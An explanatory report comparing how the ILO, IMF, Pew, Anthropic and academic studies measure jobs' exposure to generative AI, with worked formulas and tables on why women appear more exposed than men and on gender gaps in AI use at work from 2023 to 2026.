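Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started from O*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations. It lists 19,265 tasks, each belonging to one occupation. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, scored an occupation in four steps:

1. They asked of each task whether a language model would at least halve the time an average worker needs, with no loss of quality.
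2. They rated the task as directly exposed if a chatbot alone would do this, as partly exposed if it would take extra software built on the model, and otherwise as unexposed. A program that searches a company's own records is an example of such software.
3. They turned the ratings into numbers: 1 for direct exposure, 0.5 for partial exposure and 0 for none.
4. They averaged the numbers across the occupation's tasks, usually giving double weight to those that O*NET calls core tasks.

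**Score = Σ (weight × rating) / Σ weight**

A correspondence clerk, who answers customers' letters, can serve as an example. The table reduces her job to four invented tasks.

| Task | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to customers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Find an order in the company's records | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correct the spelling in outgoing letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry post to other departments | 1 | 0 | 0 |
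| **Total** | **6** | | **4** |

The clerk's score is 4/6, or 0.67. Eloundou and colleagues also calculated a lower version, which ignores the extra software and would give her 0.50, and an upper version, which counts it fully and would give her 0.83. A dishwasher who washes plates, stacks them and mops the floor scores 0 on all three versions.

The real scores are further apart. With all tasks weighted equally, correspondence clerks scored 0.95 on GPT-4's ratings, one of the highest scores of any occupation. Their score was the same in the lower version, so a chatbot alone was enough for every exposed task on their list. Dishwashers and roofers' helpers were among 34 occupations with no exposed tasks.

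The clerk's score of 0.67 is an average across her tasks that ignores how long each one takes, so it does not mean that software could save two-thirds of her working hours. Drafting replies may take up most of her week or very little of it. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that barbers scored fairly high because the method ignored how important each task was to the job.

### Who rated the tasks

Both people and GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, rated the tasks. The researchers rated activities that were clearly physical. People who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models rated most of the others. These reviewers knew what the models could do, but they had little experience of most of the occupations and often did not know which occupation an activity came from.

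People and GPT-4 chose the same category for only about 66% of tasks. GPT-4's own ratings matched only 76% of the time when the researchers reworded its instructions. Many of these differences cancelled out in the averages, so the typical occupation scored 0.30 from people and 0.34 from GPT-4. They mattered more at the top of the scale. On the upper version of the score, people rated 15 occupations as completely exposed, while GPT-4 gave 86 that rating, including legal secretaries.

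The raters had to imagine a model that could handle about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year, so the estimates depended heavily on software that others had yet to build. In the 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, 1.8% of American jobs had more than half their tasks exposed to a simple chatbot. The share rose to just over 46% when the researchers included such software.

In GPT-4's ratings, occupations that typically require some college education but no degree, a group that includes bookkeeping clerks, had an average exposure score of 0.53, compared with 0.51 for occupations that require a bachelor's degree. Typical pay in the first group was $40,970 a year, about half that in the second. Many readers nevertheless saw language models as a threat mainly to professionals, because better-paid occupations generally scored higher.

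### The ILO's split between automation and augmentation

Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open whether a faster worker would keep her job. The ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, tried to separate the jobs that AI might take over from those it might assist. For *Generative AI and jobs* (2023), Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond had GPT-4 score about 3,100 tasks from the international classification of occupations. Scores ran from 0, for a task the model could not do, to 1, for a task it could do entirely.

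The ILO then looked at the average score of the tasks in each occupation and at the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. If a job has four tasks that score 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is only 0.05. The model can do most of every task, so the ILO classed such jobs as having potential for automation. If the tasks instead score 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The model can do one task well, but the employer still needs a person for the others, so the ILO classed such jobs as having potential for augmentation.

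Gmyrek and colleagues predicted that generative AI would augment far more jobs than it automated. They expected the largest effects in richer countries, where more people do clerical work, and called the effects "highly gendered" because so many clerical workers are women. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite ILO estimates that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to automation, compared with 0.4% in low-income ones. In high-income countries, the share was 8.5% for women and 3.9% for men.

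The split assumes that tasks a machine cannot do will protect the jobs of the people who do them. Hunt and Hunt had reasoned much the same way about secretaries, whose numbers then fell. Employment could also fall in a job that the ILO classed as open to augmentation if one worker using AI can do what two did before.

### The IMF's adjustment for complementarity

Researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) measured complementarity from the setting in which people work instead of from their tasks. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) starts from an older exposure index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which covers AI in general, including language models. The index links ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities, such as understanding speech. It then scores occupations by how much they rely on the abilities that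 AI shares.

To this Pizzinelli and colleagues added a complementarity score, θ, based on O*NET's descriptions of working conditions and training. It is the average of six components:

- communication: talking face to face and speaking in public
- responsibility: for results and for other people's health
- physical conditions: working outdoors or close to other people
- criticality: how serious mistakes are, and how often and how freely the worker makes decisions
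- routine: how little of the job machines already do and how loosely structured it is
- skills: how much education and training the job requires.

Divided by 100, θ runs from 0.31 for people who cut and trim materials by hand to 0.78 for oral surgeons. The adjustment is:

**Adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))**

Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure in the Felten index, but lawyers have much higher complementarity. If both had an exposure of 0.80, and complementarity (θ) were 0.70 for the lawyer and 0.45 for the telemarketer, the lawyer's adjusted exposure would be 0.80 × 0.61 = 0.49 and the telemarketer's would be 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.69. The adjustment can lower an occupation's score by at most 47%, so no exposed job is rated as safe.

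Before the adjustment, managers were about as exposed as clerical workers. Afterwards clerical workers had the highest average of any broad occupational group.

Pizzinelli and colleagues called a job highly exposed if its original score was above the median occupation's. In the United States, 68% of women and 51% of men had such jobs. Women were also more exposed than men in Britain, Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. In India, the sixth country in the study, women were less exposed than men (24% against 28%) because many Indian women work in agriculture or unskilled manual jobs.

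The highly exposed jobs then fall into two groups, according to whether their complementarity is above or below the median. Women are more likely than men to be in each group, so the gap between the sexes remains. Many women have professional jobs with high complementarity, and many others have clerical jobs with low complementarity. Men are more often managers, whose jobs have the highest complementarity, but there are fewer managers than professionals.

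Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) concluded from such results, in *Gen-AI*, that women were more exposed than men but also better placed to benefit. A follow-up the next year, *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI*, described women in most of the six countries as both more likely to benefit and more vulnerable to disruption. Both statements concern women as a group, but the benefits and losses would largely go to different women, so the time a doctor saves on her notes would not compensate a payroll clerk who loses her job.

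The index also depends on judgement. Pizzinelli and colleagues chose 11 of O*NET's 57 working conditions and gave the six components equal weight because nobody knew which would matter most. They warned that the protection could weaken as AI became more accurate and people trusted it with more responsibility. Workers in jobs with high complementarity could still lose out if they lacked the skills to use the technology.

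### Pew's study and the size of the gap

In July 2023 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a simpler comparison, *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (Kochhar, 2023). It used 41 broad activities, such as "getting information", that O*NET rates for importance in every occupation. Pew's researchers judged AI likely to replace or assist 16 of these activities and unlikely to affect nine. The "most exposed" jobs were the quarter of occupations in which the 16 activities mattered most relative to the others.

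By this measure, 21% of American women and 17% of men had one of the most exposed jobs in 2022. A separate ranking, based on the nine activities that AI was unlikely to affect, put 22% of women and 24% of men in the least exposed jobs.

The Kenan Institute, a business research centre at the University of North Carolina, published higher estimates for the United States. Its widely quoted 2023 comparison put 79% of working women and 58% of working men in exposed occupations. The threshold must have been low, since about two-thirds of all workers were above it.

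| Source | Jobs counted | Women | Men | Women's share ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Potential for automation, high-income countries | 8.5% | 3.9% | 2.2 |
| Pizzinelli and colleagues | Exposure above the median occupation, Brazil | 52% | 32% | 1.6 |
| Kenan Institute | Exposed occupations, United States | 79% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Pizzinelli and colleagues | Exposure above the median occupation, United States | 68% | 51% | 1.3 |
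| Kochhar | Most exposed quarter of occupations, United States | 21% | 17% | 1.2 |
| Pizzinelli and colleagues | Exposure above the median occupation, India | 24% | 28% | 0.9 |

The gap between women and men is widest in the ILO's figures, where clerical work makes up much of the exposed category. The American measures also count many professional and technical jobs, and men hold a large share of these, so the gap is smaller. Depending on the source, a journalist in 2023 could accurately report that women were more than twice as likely as men to be at risk, or only slightly more likely.

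In Pew's data, the most exposed women and men also had different kinds of jobs. Five occupations, most of them administrative, employed 5.8 million of the 14.6 million women in the most exposed jobs, or about 40%. The five largest occupations for men employed 28% of the men in such jobs. Women in the most exposed jobs earned an average of $28 an hour, slightly less than the $29 earned by women with medium exposure. Men in the most exposed jobs earned $39, compared with $31 for men with medium exposure.

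The researchers also disagreed about work that involves dealing with people, which many women do. Pew's team rated "performing for or working directly with the public" as highly exposed, because AI could answer most customers' questions and complaints. Eloundou and colleagues told raters to treat tasks requiring a lot of human interaction as unexposed. Pizzinelli and colleagues counted face-to-face contact as a reason to expect AI to assist workers. A receptionist's exposure rating therefore depended partly on whether researchers thought visitors would accept a machine in her place.

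### Earlier measures that pointed to men

Before ChatGPT, some of the best-known measures of exposure had suggested that new technology would affect men more than women. By late 2019 the economist Michael Webb had compared the wording of patents with the wording of job tasks to give jobs separate scores for exposure to robots, software and AI. If many robot patents described lifting and welding, jobs that involved lifting and welding got a high robot score. Exposure to robots was mostly in low-skilled work, exposure to software in middle-skilled work and exposure to AI in high-skilled work.

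Kochhar notes that low-paid workers, people who had not finished high school and younger men were more exposed to robots than others. In 2019, researchers at the Brookings Institution applied Webb's AI scores to American workers and also found that men were more exposed than women. AI patents at that time often concerned tasks such as monitoring machinery and analysing images, and far fewer described software that could write a letter.

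Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores for exposure to language models with Webb's scores across about 680 occupations. Holding pay and several other measures constant, an occupation 50 percentile points higher on Webb's robot scale had a language-model score about 0.19 lower, based on GPT-4's ratings. The same difference on his software scale was associated with a score about 0.06 higher, and on his AI scale about 0.04 higher. Language-model scores were also higher for work consisting of routine mental tasks and lower for work consisting of routine manual tasks.

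Women's greater exposure in 2023 therefore reflected the particular technology that researchers were asking about.

### What the scores left out

None of these measures included the cost of the technology. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if it was easy to imagine software that would halve the time the task took, regardless of what that software would cost to build and check. Price was a major reason why employers in the 1980s bought fewer office systems than forecasters expected.

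The measures also did not estimate how soon employers would adopt AI. Raters found it hard to agree on tasks such as negotiations, where a language model could help only if several people changed their habits, and on decisions that customarily need human oversight. Although the equipment worked, AT&T took almost sixty years to convert its exchanges to dial for comparable reasons. Later researchers tried to measure adoption using records of how people use AI.

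The scores also ignored changes in demand, such as the extra drafts that authors asked for once typists had word processors.

Another problem is that everyone in an occupation gets the same task list. Pizzinelli and colleagues applied American job descriptions to all six countries, assuming that an occupation's essential tasks vary little between countries. A clerk in India who works mainly with paper files would therefore get the same score as one in the United States who works on a screen all day. The ILO used international descriptions, but these also had only one list for each occupation. When it revised its index in 2025, it asked workers about their tasks.

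Any task list may also omit things that workers do but don't think of as tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that if occupations cannot really be broken down into tasks, most of their analysis would be invalid. A medical receptionist may calm a frightened patient or notice that someone in the waiting room is getting worse. If her task list mentions only appointments, telephone calls and records, the score will overstate how much of her job a language model could do.

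## Revised exposure estimates and why they disagree, 2025–2026

The exposure scores of 2023 depended largely on how GPT-4 and a few reviewers rated the abilities of language models. Three years later, researchers still relied on the most cited set, by Eloundou and colleagues. As *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out, that set describes the software of early 2023 and uses an American list of occupations.

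In 2025 and 2026, researchers asked workers to rate tasks, studied records of what people use AI for, and repeated the ratings with newer models. Most who compared the sexes still found women more exposed than men. But results for rich countries range from no difference, in a British study, to women being almost three times as likely as men to have one of the most exposed jobs.

### The ILO's 2025 index

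For its 2023 estimates, the ILO had GPT-4 score every task. In 2025 Gmyrek and colleagues built a new index that started from workers' own judgements:

1. They took 29,753 tasks from a Polish database of occupations, because the international classification says little about what each occupation involves.
2. They asked 1,640 workers how far generative AI could do 2,861 of these tasks. This produced 52,558 ratings, or about 18 per task.
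3. Experts reviewed the ratings and adjusted some of them.
4. The researchers trained a model on the adjusted ratings and used it to predict scores for the remaining tasks.
5. They averaged the task scores for each of the 436 occupations in the international classification.

Workers are a better source on their own jobs than GPT-4, but they may know less about what generative AI can do. They also rated fewer than one task in ten, and the estimates applied Polish task descriptions to more than 140 countries.

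The index has four levels of exposure, which depend on an occupation's average score and on how much the scores vary between its tasks. ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* defines them roughly as follows:

- level 4: a high average and little variation, so AI could do most of nearly every task
- level 3: a fairly high average, but with some tasks that are much less exposed
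- level 2: a moderate average and wide variation
- level 1: a low average, but with a few tasks that AI could largely do.

All other occupations have minimal exposure or none. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the world's workers have jobs at one of the four levels, but only 3.3% at level 4. The ILO describes such figures as upper limits, because many employers lack the money, skills or internet connections to use the technology fully.

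In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's are at level 4, a ratio of 2.7. The NE Herald reported worldwide shares of 4.7% and 2.4%. Together with the 3.3% for all workers, these worldwide shares imply that women hold about 40% of the world's jobs but more than half of those at level 4.

These figures cannot show whether women's jobs have become more exposed since the ILO's 2023 estimates, because the ILO changed both the scores and the categories. They also do not measure job losses, although ITPro reported them under the headline *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI*.

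### Shares of occupations and shares of workers

In March 2026 the ILO published a research brief on generative AI and gender equality. Its most widely quoted figures are shares of occupations. According to the ILO, 29% of occupations in which most workers are women are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of those in which most workers are men. At the highest levels of exposure, the shares are 16% and 3%.

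These percentages give a small occupation the same weight as a large one. If three of a country's ten mostly female occupations are exposed, the share of occupations exposed is 30%, however many women work in those three. They might account for half of all working women if they are secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks, but only 2% if they are typists, proofreaders and switchboard operators. The brief also puts the exposed share of women's employment above 40% in several countries, including Switzerland, Britain and the Philippines.

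A summary on the website DevelopmentAid, credited to the ILO, nevertheless gave the figures as "29% of women's jobs at risk compared to 16% of men's". The 29% counts occupations at any level of exposure, while the 9.6% from 2025 counts only workers at the highest level, so the difference between them does not mean that the danger to women tripled in a year.

The brief also estimates that 41% of all jobs in high-income countries have some exposure, compared with 34% in the 2025 index. The ILO's announcement did not explain the change. The mix of jobs can hardly have shifted that much in ten months. In Britain, for example, Henseke and colleagues found that the average worker moved up the exposure ranking by only 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24.

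A change of method is more likely. *Disruption without dividend?*, a study by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler that the ILO released with the World Bank in 2026, covered 135 countries and let an occupation's exposure differ between them. If the brief used these estimates, office workers in rich countries may have scored higher because they do more of their work on computers. A different sample of countries could also have raised the figure, as could a small change in the scores that moved one or two large occupations over the threshold. The estimate for low-income countries was 11% both times, so whatever changed mainly affected richer countries.

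The brief also discusses the jobs that AI may create. Women made up about 30% of the world's AI workforce in 2022, only 4 percentage points more than in 2016. When telephone companies automated their exchanges, the new engineering jobs likewise went mostly to men.

### Where women are less exposed

According to the ILO's brief, women are more exposed than men in 88% of countries. *The Jagged Global Economy*, published in July 2026, puts the share at 91% (126 of 138 countries). It combines the ILO's 2025 scores with each country's employment figures, so its result does not independently confirm the ILO's.

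The study finds that the difference between women's and men's average scores is 13.7% of the national average in the typical country. Differences in the share of women and men who do white-collar work account for about half of the variation between countries, or 88% if sales jobs are included. Women's greater exposure on this index therefore comes from sales jobs as well as office work.

| Country | Women's average score | Men's average score |
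|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Philippines | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| India | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Pakistan | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Indian and Pakistani women have lower scores than men mainly because so many of them work in agriculture or household businesses. But farming cannot explain a similar gap among Indian graduates. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of caste and AI that also uses the ILO's scores, found that upper-caste women with degrees were 0.21 standard deviations less exposed than upper-caste men with degrees. Many of these women are teachers or health workers, whose jobs score low and, according to the study, also offer fewer chances to benefit from AI.

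The results can also change when researchers score industries instead of occupations. Garg and colleagues calculated the share of women's and men's work that technology could take over without leaving a worker at the centre of the task. Across 88 countries, women were more concentrated than men in occupations with a lot of such work. A comparison by industry in 72 countries also found women more exposed overall, but in high-income countries men were more exposed.

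The comparison by industry counts a secretary in a car factory as a factory worker. Garg and colleagues include robots and conventional software as well as AI, and they rate manufacturing as more exposed in richer countries, where firms can afford the machines. Many women in those countries work in health and education, which probably explains the reversal. The comparison by occupation is more useful for clerical workers, because the same software can take over a secretary's tasks in a car factory or a hospital.

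### Counting what people use AI for

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a measure of observed exposure. Its researchers Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory took the task lists of American occupations and checked which tasks people were using Claude for at work.

A task counts only if it passes two tests. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings from 2023 must class it as at least partly exposed, and people must have used Claude for it often enough. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, give the minimum as 100 recorded uses. A task that passes scores 1 if Claude does all of it and 0.5 if Claude only assists a person, with values in between where people use it both ways. Then:

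**Observed exposure = Σ (share of working time × task score)**

A hypothetical payroll clerk spends half her time entering data, 30% answering questions from staff and 20% filing paper. If Claude enters the data by itself but only helps with the questions, her observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. If Claude only helped with both tasks, her observed exposure would be 0.40. Unlike Eloundou and colleagues' scores, the measure therefore gives more weight to uses that could replace her.

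Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data-entry keyers scored 67%. In most occupations, observed use was far below what was possible in theory. Language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but people were using Claude for only 33% of it.

Massenkoff and McCrory used survey data from just before ChatGPT's release to compare the quarter of American workers with the highest exposure scores to the 30% who scored zero. The share of women was 16 percentage points higher in the most exposed group. But that group also earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group.

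Data-entry keyers and customer service representatives alone could not produce such a pay gap, so the most exposed group must also contain many well-paid professionals, such as programmers and financial analysts. The group with no exposure includes cooks, mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers. Much of the 16-point difference may therefore reflect the large number of men in manual work rather than the large number of women in clerical work. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 45% of workers who fall between the two groups, so it cannot show how much more likely a woman is than a man to have a highly exposed job.

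### The limits of one company's records

Claude's users are not representative of American workers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52% of use by businesses, but only 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

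A low score can therefore mean that AI is of little use in a job, or that the people who do the job use a different AI tool. Anthropic's records don't include a secretary's work with Microsoft Copilot, provided by her employer, but they include a great deal of work by programmers, who are mostly men. This probably makes men's work look more exposed than it would in records that covered all workers and all AI tools.

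Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's exposure measure, weighting each occupation by its share of American jobs. Anthropic had found that the government expects slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure. After the adjustment, that relationship was 45% weaker. If a government used the unadjusted ranking to distribute a $10 billion retraining fund, 39% of the money would go to occupations that do not count as exposed in the adjusted ranking.

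The adjustment corrects for differences in Claude use between occupations, but not within them. If accountants who use Claude do different tasks from other accountants, the score will still describe only the users.

Observed exposure also depends on the older ratings it was meant to improve on. A task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed in 2023 scores zero in Anthropic's measure, even if many people now use Claude for it. Such tasks accounted for only 3% of recorded use, so the zero scores make little difference so far, but they will matter more as models become able to do things that seemed impossible in 2023.

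### How much the choice of rater matters

Henseke and colleagues used nine language models, and the estimates of how many British jobs were highly exposed varied widely between them. The models' rankings of jobs by exposure varied much less, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Switching between versions of Google's models changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model.

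The definition of exposure had a similar effect. Henseke and colleagues counted a task as exposed if AI could save at least 25% of the time it takes. When they raised this to 50%, the threshold Eloundou and colleagues had used, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of jobs hardly changed. The claim that "a third of women have highly exposed jobs" is therefore much less reliable than the claim that secretaries are more exposed than nurses.

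On average, women's jobs ranked 0.04 percentile points above men's, and no model put the gap at more than two points in either direction. The choice of model therefore cannot explain why this study found no difference between women and men in Britain while the ILO, using different methods, lists Britain among the countries where more than 40% of women's employment is exposed.

All nine models could still share the same mistake, which averaging their answers would not remove. They were probably trained on many of the same articles about which jobs AI will affect, and the workers in the ILO's survey may have read some of those articles too.

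### Professional work

Professional jobs more likely explain the difference between the British and ILO results. Henseke and colleagues asked whether AI could save time, which it can do for a lawyer or a manager as well as for a clerk. In their ranking, senior managers, professionals and technicians were at the 69th percentile on average. A group combining clerical staff with junior managers and associate professionals was at the 65th, and one combining skilled trades and personal services was at the 29th. British women often work in offices or schools, which tend to rank high, but also in care, which ranks low. Men are spread between well-paid desk jobs and manual work, so the averages for women and men are almost equal.

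The ILO's level 4 includes only occupations in which AI could do most of nearly every task. Few professional jobs qualify, because they usually include some tasks that need a person. Clerical jobs make up much of level 4, and women hold most of them. Pizzinelli and colleagues at the IMF had also separated professionals from clerks, by treating responsibility and face-to-face contact as features that make AI less likely to replace a worker.

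Estimates also differ in how they count work that a chatbot could speed up only with extra software. Eloundou and colleagues usually gave such work half credit. Mouchel and colleagues had seven freely available models re-rate nearly 19,000 tasks, on the assumption that AI could browse the web and use ordinary office programs. They produced one set of scores from the ratings alone and another fitted to records of Claude use. The table shows how many Americans, in millions, work in occupations that score above 0.5.

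| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 scores | New scores | New scores fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both sets of new scores put more people in exposed jobs than the 2023 scores do when extra software gets no credit. With full credit, they put far fewer people in exposed jobs, because the newer models much less often rated extra software as helpful. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give, because it depends on whether "exposed" should refer to the software people have now or software that somebody might build.

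With half credit, the scores fitted to Claude use were well below the 2023 scores in office support and healthcare, but rose from 0.49 to 0.60 in legal work. The models had instructions to judge each task by its most time-consuming part. The score for court reporters, who record speech as people talk, fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Women hold most American jobs in office support and healthcare, so these changes probably reduce women's average exposure more than men's.

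Exposure is also more concentrated among well-paid workers in the new scores. In 2023, average exposure among the best-paid fifth of American workers was 2.8 times that of the worst-paid fifth. The ratio was 3.9 in the new scores and 4.9 after the researchers fitted them to Claude use. Because many of Claude's users are programmers and other professionals, part of the increase reflects who uses Claude rather than what AI can do.

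Teaching, which employs many women, is especially hard to classify. *The Privilege of Exposure* treats it as unexposed. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, report scores by Felten and colleagues that put education and library jobs about one standard deviation above average in exposure to language models. Those scores depend on the mental abilities a job requires, such as understanding written text, and the American list of occupations includes dozens of kinds of university lecturer. A measure that gave more weight to supervising a classroom of small children would rank teaching lower. If education counts as highly exposed, women's average exposure rises without any change in clerical work.

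A high exposure score also does not mean AI does the work well. Sartor and colleagues cite evaluations in which experienced workers judged answers from 41 language models. In legal work, AI could save time on 85% of tasks, but the workers accepted only 49.8% of the answers for those tasks, the lowest rate of any occupational group. The models dated from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

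### Robots and men's jobs

Women are more exposed than men to language models, but not to robots. Sartor and colleagues listed 16 things that robots can do or that developers hope they will do, such as gripping objects, moving over rough ground and planning a route. They had a language model rate how closely each one relates to 52 human abilities, then scored 774 American occupations by the abilities they require.

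Scores are in standard deviations above or below the average occupation. Robot exposure averaged +1.11 in the occupations with the smallest share of women and fell as that share rose, to −0.48 in the occupations with the largest. The next table compares robot exposure with exposure to language models, again using Felten and colleagues' scores.

| Occupations | Robots | Language models |
|---|---|---|
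| Construction and extraction | +1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and moving goods | +1.01 | −0.73 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Healthcare practitioners | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | +0.69 |

Across 22 such groups, the two rankings are almost exact opposites, so studies that include robots, such as Garg and colleagues', may disagree with those that cover only language models.

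The robot scores are more speculative than those for language models. They show how closely the abilities a job requires match what robots might do if current research succeeds, and they leave out cost, safety rules and whether today's robots work well enough. A language model needs only a computer, which most offices already have, while a robot has to be bought, installed and maintained. Clerical workers may therefore face automation sooner than builders or drivers, even if their jobs have the same exposure scores.

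Some manual jobs that many women have traditionally held are also highly exposed to robots. Sewing-machine operators, hand sewers and clothes pressers were among the five most exposed of the 774 occupations.

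## Differences between women and men in using AI at work, 2023–2026

Women are more likely than men to have office jobs that language models could affect, but in the first surveys after ChatGPT's release, they were less likely to use them. The gap has since narrowed, although men still use AI more often. How much the gap matters for displacement depends on whether using AI makes a worker's job safer, and there is little direct evidence on that.

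### The early gap

In *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) pooled 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found that men used generative AI more than women in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. Women were 24.6% less likely to use it, according to the essay *Are women missing out on AI*. eWeek rounded this down to 20% in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*. These differences are relative, so if 40% of men used AI, about 30% of women would, a gap of about 10 percentage points. Otis and colleagues also found that women used AI less even when researchers offered both sexes the same access.

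*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports a survey of 18,000 people in Denmark, carried out between November 2023 and January 2024. It covered 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks and customer support staff. About 41% had used ChatGPT for work. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have done so than men in the same occupation. Allowing for age, experience, earnings and wealth reduced the gap to 14 points, and comparing people in the same workplace with a similar mix of tasks reduced it to 12.

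### The 2024 European survey

Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses the European Working Conditions Survey, which covered about 36,600 workers in 35 countries through face-to-face interviews, mostly in the first half of 2024. Interviewers asked whether people used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT as an example. Among men, 13.8% said yes, compared with 9.7% of women.

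Henseke then compared women and men who were alike in more and more respects, using a slightly smaller sample.

| Women and men with the same | Gap in use (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Country, age group and migrant status | 4.3 |
| Also education and seniority | 5.6 |
| Also occupation, computer use and type of task | 4.4 |
| Also industry, workplace size and form of employment | 4.0 |

The gap widens in the second row because women, given their education and seniority, would be expected to use AI more than they did. Occupation and type of task account for some of the difference, but the gap in the last row is almost the same as in the first. Henseke sorted occupations into about 40 broad groups, so women and men in the same group may still do different jobs. The Danish comparison of people with similar tasks suggests that these job differences cannot explain the whole gap.

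Most of the gap came from highly exposed jobs. In the least exposed fifth of jobs, women and men used AI about equally. In the most exposed fifth, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use it than women in the same occupational group. The gap could be larger there partly because nearly a quarter of workers used AI, compared with only 1.5% in the least exposed fifth. The most exposed occupations were in computing, followed by legal, social and cultural professions, so this gap may not apply to clerical work.

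### Smaller differences in 2025 and 2026

For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in May–June 2025 and again in January–February 2026. Men used generative AI for work more than women did in every country except Germany, by an average of 4 points.

In percentage points, that is the same gap as in Henseke's study. But about a third of the workers surveyed by Bick and colleagues used AI, compared with 12% of Henseke's, so women were only about 11% less likely than men to use it, compared with 30% in Henseke's data. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) cites earlier American research by three of the same economists that put the gap at 8.45 points.

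Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Lean In, an organisation that promotes women's careers, reports a March 2026 survey of 1,015 American adults in *Women use AI less often at work and get less credit*. The next table compares the results of these two surveys and Henseke's.

| Source | Measure | Men | Women | Women's share ÷ men's |
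|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henseke | Use AI at work, Europe, 2024 | 13.8% | 9.7% | 0.70 |
| Pew Research Center | Ever use chatbots, 2024 | 39% | 28% | 0.72 |
| Pew Research Center | Ever use chatbots, 2026 | 50% | 47% | 0.94 |
| Pew Research Center | Use chatbots daily, 2026 | 27% | 20% | 0.74 |
| Pew Research Center | Use chatbots for work tasks, employed adults, 2026 | 40% | 35% | 0.88 |
| Lean In | Have ever used AI at work, 2026 | 78% | 73% | 0.94 |
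| Lean In | Use AI at work daily or constantly, 2026 | 33% | 27% | 0.82 |

Women are now nearly as likely as men to use AI, but they still use it less often. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the gap in whether people use AI fell from 11 percentage points in 2024 to 3 in 2026. Pew changed its question slightly between those years, but probably not enough to explain the fall. Its figures for daily use include use outside work. Lean In surveyed at most about 500 people of each sex, so chance alone could produce a difference of 5 or 6 points in its results.

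Women and men also differ in which tools they use. In Pew Research Center's survey, 44% of both women and men used ChatGPT, but 22% of men and 13% of women used Copilot, which Microsoft builds into its office programs. Men may be more likely to have employers that supply Copilot, but Pew did not ask who provided it.

### Why women use AI less

Occupation explains little of the gap, as the Danish and European comparisons show. Danish women were also about as optimistic as men about the technology. On average, both groups thought ChatGPT could halve the time for about 37% of the tasks in their occupation.

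Women are more likely than men to say they need training. Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers why they did not intend to use ChatGPT for tasks on which they thought it would save a lot of time, and 45% of the women said they needed training first. But Bick and colleagues found that employers' AI training did not predict whether workers used AI, after accounting for encouragement and access to tools. Some of the Danish workers who mentioned training may have meant that they were unfamiliar with ChatGPT, since people who had already tried it were less likely to give this reason.

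Encouragement from employers and access to tools predicted whether workers used AI. In Lean In's survey, 37% of men and 30% of women said their manager encouraged them to use AI. Even if that difference is real, it could explain only part of the gap in use between men and women. If encouragement raised a worker's chance of using AI by 30 percentage points, for example, the 7-point difference in encouragement would produce a gap in use of about 2 points. Encouragement may also be partly a result of use, because managers may encourage people who already use AI.

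Confidence seems to explain only a small part of the gap in AI use. In Pew Research Center's survey, 22% of men and 15% of women were extremely or very confident in using chatbots. Danish women were more often unsure than men how much time ChatGPT would save, but adjusting for this only reduced the gap between men and women in the same workplace from 11.8 percentage points to 10.4. People also gain confidence by using a tool, so women may be less confident because they use AI less.

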